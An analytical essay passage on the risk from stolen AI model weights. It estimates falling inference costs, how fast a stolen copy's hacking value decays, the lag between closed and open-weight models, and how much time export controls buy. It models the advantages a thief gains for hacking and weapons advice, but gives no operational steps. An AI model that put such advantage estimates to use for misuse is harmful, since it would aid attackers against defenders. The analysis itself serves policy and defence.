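One change is that hardware gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye write that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing and 54 times as fast as the cost of electricity. They must be comparing exponential rates, because dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI by 54 would mean that electricity got more expensive. Computing power per dollar therefore grows by a factor of 13^(1/6), or about 1.5, per year.

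Another cause is better algorithms. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked only at open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that compares such estimates. Together, hardware and algorithms explain a fall of about 4.6-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 3 presumably comes from competition and differences between the two studies. Roodman and Bye report a similar figure, 4.7, for older levels of performance. This fits their explanation, but the match may be luck.

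| Cause | Rough size per year | Effect for someone who keeps the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5-fold | Helps if they can rent or buy newer chips |
| Better software for running models | Part of the threefold algorithmic gain | Helps even on the same chips |
| Smaller and better models | The rest of the threefold gain | Helps only if they switch to one |
| Competition between sellers | Up to about 3-fold | None, because they don't pay a seller |

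Suppose better software accounts for half of the algorithmic gain, or about 1.7-fold a year. After two years, someone with the old weights and access to new chips could run them for about a seventh of the original cost. Someone still using the old chips could run them for a third of the original cost. A customer could buy the same performance for 1/169 of the original price.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because newer frontier models are both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This would hurt a thief who wants to sell access to a stolen model, but it matters less to a criminal who only needs the old model to be good enough.

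Epoch AI cited the same trend in response to Ord's argument about running costs, arguing that inference might not remain a burden because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. But someone short of chips gets much of that saving by switching to a newer free model. Over time, falling costs therefore increase the danger from people with few chips much more than the danger from any particular stolen copy.

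### How a fixed copy ages

How quickly a stolen copy loses its value depends on what the holder uses it for. Its advice on biological weapons would be about as useful in five years as it is now, because the biology stays the same. However, suppliers might by then be stricter about who can buy the materials.

Hacking ability ages faster, because defenders fix flaws. Suppose a stolen model could find 100 flaws in the software that a group of companies uses. Defenders fix a fifth of the remaining flaws every month, and new code adds five that the model could also find. Then

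flaws next month = 0.8 × flaws this month + 5

About 30 flaws remain after a year, and the number eventually settles at 25. If software makers check their code with newer models, so that only one such flaw a month gets through, 11 or 12 remain after a year and the number settles at 5. Fixing old flaws therefore won't make the copy useless if new software keeps being released with the same kinds of flaw. An organisation that never installs updates stays as vulnerable to the copy as it was on the day of the theft.

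Defenders also get more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In the earlier example, an attacker with a small cluster had a 99% chance of finding at least one of 500 flaws before defenders with 10,000 GPUs did. If the defenders' capacity grew at that rate and the attacker's stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 65% after one year and 20% after two. Better models for the defenders would lower it further.

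### How far free models trail the frontier

Once a free model is just as good as the stolen one, the stolen copy adds no further harm, even if it still works. Researchers measure how quickly this happens by the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well.

AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both estimated the lag for hacking, and CAISI also tested general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of its own. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

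| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 months |
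| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro overall | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Even for one model, GLM-5.2, the lag in the table ranges from four to seven months, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on another Artificial Analysis index, puts it at 3.4 months. The lag was longest on the cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan.

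Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident.

The estimates also cover different models. AISI published its figure before the Kimi K3 weights were available, and Epoch AI published its October figure before the K3.1 Pro weights came out on 4 November. A single strong release can shorten the lag by months, and developers can lengthen it by holding weights back. Z.ai, for example, delayed the GLM-5.3 weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

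K3.1 Pro's overall lag is probably a poor guide to its lag in hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction was modest. The Next Web reported that it lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the older K3 had scored 33%. So K3.1 Pro may well have shortened the hacking lag too, though by less than it would have without the reduction.

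Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't stay near the frontier for long. When it launched in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New closed models probably account for most of the wider gap, although Artificial Analysis also occasionally changes the tests in the index.

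### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The time for which a stolen model offers something that free models don't is roughly

months ahead = L − t − s

where L is the open-weight lag, t is the number of months between the model's public release and the theft, and s is the number of months the thief needs to get it running. If the theft happens before the release, t is negative.

L should be the lag on the day the free model's weights come out. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and by Raschka's measure K3.1 Pro matched it 64 days later. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and had it running on 1 October would have been ahead of the free models for about five weeks. Raschka's figure of 93 days for 3 December is the age of K3.1 Pro's level of performance on that date, and it grows by one every day until a better free model appears.

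The table assumes that the thief needs one month to get the model running. The two-month lag corresponds to K3.1 Pro's overall result, and the four- and seven-month lags correspond to AISI's range for hacking.

| Time of the theft | Months ahead if L = 2 | Months ahead if L = 4 | Months ahead if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| On release day | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months after release | 0 | 0 | 3 |
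| 6 months after release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most valuable model to steal is therefore one that the developer hasn't released. Raschka compares free models only with publicly available closed ones and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A stolen copy of Claude Mythos Preview would still have given a hacker a real advantage in June 2026. The best free model at the time, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that free models had come close enough to the frontier to settle the argument about restricting Mythos Preview.

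A free model also has to run on the holder's machine. K3.1 Pro doesn't fit on one server with H200s, but a stolen model with 1 trillion parameters does. The owner of such a server would keep an advantage until a smaller free model became as good as the stolen one. The wait is longer on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year. If the stolen model is the larger one, someone with few chips may be better off with a free model from the start.

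Further training can keep a stolen copy ahead of free models for longer. K3's weights were 95 days behind the frontier when they came out at the end of July, so by 4 November an unchanged copy would have been more than six months behind. K3.1 Pro, the further-trained version, was 64 days behind, so the extra training had gained about four months. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

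Few thieves could do the same. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. A small cluster would need about 40 years to repeat the reinforcement learning used for Grok 4. Moonshot may have used much less, but someone with a stolen copy and one server is still unlikely to come close to that amount. A state with thousands of chips could keep a stolen model up to date. It could also apply its own training methods to the stolen model, which would be a better starting point than it could have built itself.

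When a free model catches up with the stolen one, that doesn't undo what the holder has already done. A hacker who used the stolen model to get into a network may still be there, and someone who got working instructions for a weapon can keep them.

### Buying time with controls

Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models how falling costs affect attempts to keep dangerous AI away from untrustworthy actors. In the model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls. The authorities will tolerate access by some actors and have to stop the rest. The number they have to stop grows even if no policy changes, and the work may eventually be more than they can sustain.

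Sytsma concludes that control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. They appear to correspond to the steps of the model:

- the cost of acquisition falls far enough that more actors want the capability than the authorities will tolerate;
- the burden of enforcement grows with the number of those actors;
- that burden exceeds what the authorities can sustain.

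Export controls and rules for cloud providers make the capability more expensive to acquire, which mainly deters actors for whom it is barely worth the price. Sytsma also recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Neither approach gives permanent control, so the time gained should go into downstream defences, at the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm.

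A simple calculation, which is not Sytsma's, shows how much time such controls might buy. If a control multiplies the cost of acquisition by m, and that cost falls by a factor of g every year, then

years bought = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

For an actor who has to train a model, a reasonable value for g is about 4.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Cheaper hardware contributes another 1.5-fold. At that rate, a control that makes training ten times as expensive delays the actor by about 19 months, and one that doubles the cost delays them by less than six.

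A leak cuts the cost of access to a frontier model much more abruptly than the yearly decline in training costs does. Gemini Ultra, for instance, cost nearly $200 million to train. Once the weights of such a model are public, anyone can run it on a rented server for about $17,000 a month. Falling 4.3-fold a year, the cost of training would take more than six years to drop that far. If a thief keeps the weights secret, the cost falls only for the thief, so the authorities have a single actor to stop, though they may not know who it is.

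However, defenders lose far less than those six years to a leak, because criminals don't have to wait until they can all afford a training run. Companies such as Moonshot pay for the training and then give the weights away. If they publish an equally good model two to seven months after the closed one comes out, a leak on release day brings general access forward by only that long. If no company were willing to publish a model with the dangerous ability, defenders would lose far more time.

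AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone else has something similar. A few months is enough to fix many known flaws in a web browser but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers. A leak on release day would eliminate nearly all of that time.

Chip controls would still raise costs after a leak, but those costs would be much smaller. Even if the controls made the server ten times as expensive to rent, it would cost about $170,000 a month, which a state or a large crime syndicate could pay. Controls on laboratory materials or on the accounts that receive stolen money would be as effective after a leak as before it, if they were already in place.
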